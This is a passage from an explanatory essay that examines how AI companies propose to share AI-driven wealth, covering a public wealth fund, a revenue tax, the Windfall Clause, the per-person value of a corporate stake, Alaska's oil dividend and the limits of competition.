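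The Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to do so, though the public learned of this only on 30 September. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published two days later and based on internal messages, attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. Seven of them had also given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had already given.

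Brockman's stated reason was that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He did not say that rich donors have too much influence, so the decision is better evidence that employees can restrain an AI company's leaders than that he shares Altman's worry about concentrated power, for which it is poor evidence. Employees can do this because the company needs them, and that may change. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. People who merely receive an income from AI would have no work to withhold.

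OpenAI has changed its position on some bills too. After staff complained about its support for the Illinois bill limiting AI companies' liability, it stopped backing that bill and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer calls much stronger. It also praised California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as possible models for federal law, and by September it was backing two bills that would require independent audits of AI labs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

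These changes make it harder to argue that OpenAI opposes all outside control. But the bills are mainly about safety, and a company could comply with every one while its owners kept all the profits. A company's position on a tax it would have to pay would be a better test of the promise to spread prosperity.

### Proposals for sharing the income

AI leaders have suggested several such schemes. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a public wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult would receive a distribution. In May 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government to redistribute. He admitted that this would be against his financial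 interest.

Altman has also wondered whether people should receive computing power instead of money. In a 2024 podcast he imagined everyone getting a share of a future model's capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. This would give people a tool as well as an income, and someone with a good idea might earn more by using the share than from cash. But the share would be worth less as computing became cheaper, and worth nothing if the data centre's owner refused to provide it.

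OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers more ideas for sharing prosperity, and the company says it received more than 400 responses. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the document was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. He also pointed to lobbying by Leading the Future, which he linked to OpenAI's executives. Governments are unlikely to adopt a new tax if the industry's money helps defeat the politicians who would vote for it.

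Altman helped fund a trial in which the nonprofit OpenResearch paid 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. The trial produced useful evidence about what people do with a guaranteed income, but the payments ended with the trial. Neither the suggestions by Altman and Amodei nor OpenAI's policy paper commits a company to paying anyone.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a stranger possibility, in which AI systems run a capitalist economy of their own and decide what to reward in people. He expected people to remain useful for a while by doing whatever AI still did relatively badly. In the long run, he thought AI might become so capable and cheap that people would no longer be useful in this way, and such an economy might then emerge.

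It is unfair to call this economy his plan, because he listed it as one of several options. Another was a large universal basic income, which he suspected would be only a small part of any solution. He wrote that all of the options had "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of experimentation. He also warned that exploitation was possible and that people would have to prevent it.

Even so, the passage does not settle who would own the AI systems or who could correct their judgement. A person living in this economy would depend on a company if that company could adjust what the AI rewarded. If nobody could, she would depend on the AI alone and have no one to complain to.

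### What a stake would pay

Each person's share would be small. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $87.5 billion. Divided among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that comes to about $257 each. If the fund kept its capital and paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $10 a year.

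The table compares this with other possible payments. The revenue tax is based on OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, as reported by EconoTimes. In the bottom row, everyone gets the same amount as participants in the OpenResearch trial.

| Payment | Total per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of OpenAI's revenue | $1.5 billion | About $4 |
| 4% payout on a 5% stake in a $1.75 trillion company | $3.5 billion | About $10 |
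| Tax of 2.5% on the value of the same company | $44 billion | About $129 |
| $12,000 for everyone | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 |

The last payment costs more than 1,000 times what the stake would pay and about 80 times OpenAI's revenue. A fund with a 4% payout would need about $102 trillion in assets to finance it, the equivalent of owning 58 companies the size of Anthropic outright.

AI might make the economy so much larger that such sums became affordable. People would need the money only if AI had taken over much of the work, and by then it would presumably be producing far more, so the size of today's companies is not a good reason to dismiss the idea. But going by the figures, it seems that no company could replace wages by giving away part of itself. Replacing wages would take taxes on a large part of the economy, which only governments can levy.

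Altman's fund would pay American adults, so the Sri Lankan reader would get nothing from it, and neither would the foreign customers whose subscriptions helped make the companies valuable. If the 5% stake were shared among everyone on Earth instead, it would pay each person about 42 cents a year.

### A payment by right and a payment by choice

Suppose two women each receive $1,000 a month. Ana's payment comes from a public fund, under a law that sets the amount. Beth's comes from an AI company's programme for people who have lost their jobs. If the payments stop, Ana can vote or go to court, while Beth can only write to the company. Beth might also hesitate to criticise the company in public, even if it has never punished anyone for doing so.

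A legal right may not protect the size of the payment, though. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court later upheld his decision. The next governor won office promising to pay full dividends but struggled to do so. Alaskans have had a real say over the payment but haven't been able to rely on its size.

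A company could give Beth something closer to a right by binding itself in advance. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any enormous profits, for example those above 1% of the world's total output. Signing would cost a company little today, because no AI company earns close to that much. It would still be more informative than a statement of principles, because a company that expected to transform the economy would be giving up a large sum it might really earn.

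People could also own shares directly. Nobody could then stop Beth's dividend without stopping everyone else's. But someone short of money might sell her shares early and cheaply, as many Russians did with the privatisation vouchers they received in the 1990s, and a few buyers could end up owning most of the shares again. A fund that nobody can sell avoids this, but it makes people depend on whoever manages it.

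### Whether competition already spreads power

AI companies can reasonably reply that people don't need a share of the owners' profits as long as they have a choice of cheap AI. If competition made a $20 monthly subscription free, each customer would save $240 a year, far more than the $10 from the 5% stake. Altman told his August interviewer that AI would bring about the greatest small-business boom anyone had seen, though more slowly than he once expected. The plan he wrote with Pachocki is to give everyone on Earth a highly capable personal AI. Someone who can use it to start a business gains an income that doesn't depend on payments from a fund.

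Competition also weakens each owner's power over customers. If OpenAI treated Leila badly, she could switch to Claude. Open-weight models weaken that power further, because a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. According to SiliconANGLE, Chinese open-weight models rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic and are much cheaper to run, though they tend to trail the best models by some months. OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed. As of August, Anthropic had released no open-weight models.

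Safety is one reason for that caution. Ball, writing for himself, thinks concentrated power is the greatest long-term risk from AI, but he doesn't want the most radical decentralisation either. He argues that if anyone could easily harm millions of people, power would be badly balanced in a different way. A company can therefore have an honest reason for keeping its best model to itself, even though doing so also protects its profits.

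Cheap access spreads the use of AI more than its ownership. Most people could not run a leading model at home, so they would still need someone's data centre. A few large firms also have stakes in much of the industry. Microsoft is a major owner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic. If a chip shortage led all four providers to raise their prices, being able to choose between them would not help Leila much.

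Competition between companies does least for people whom AI has left without an income, because companies compete for customers who can pay. A woman who has lost her wages, and whose work no employer needs, has nothing to offer that would make companies compete to support her. She might have free access to an excellent chatbot and still be unable to pay her rent.
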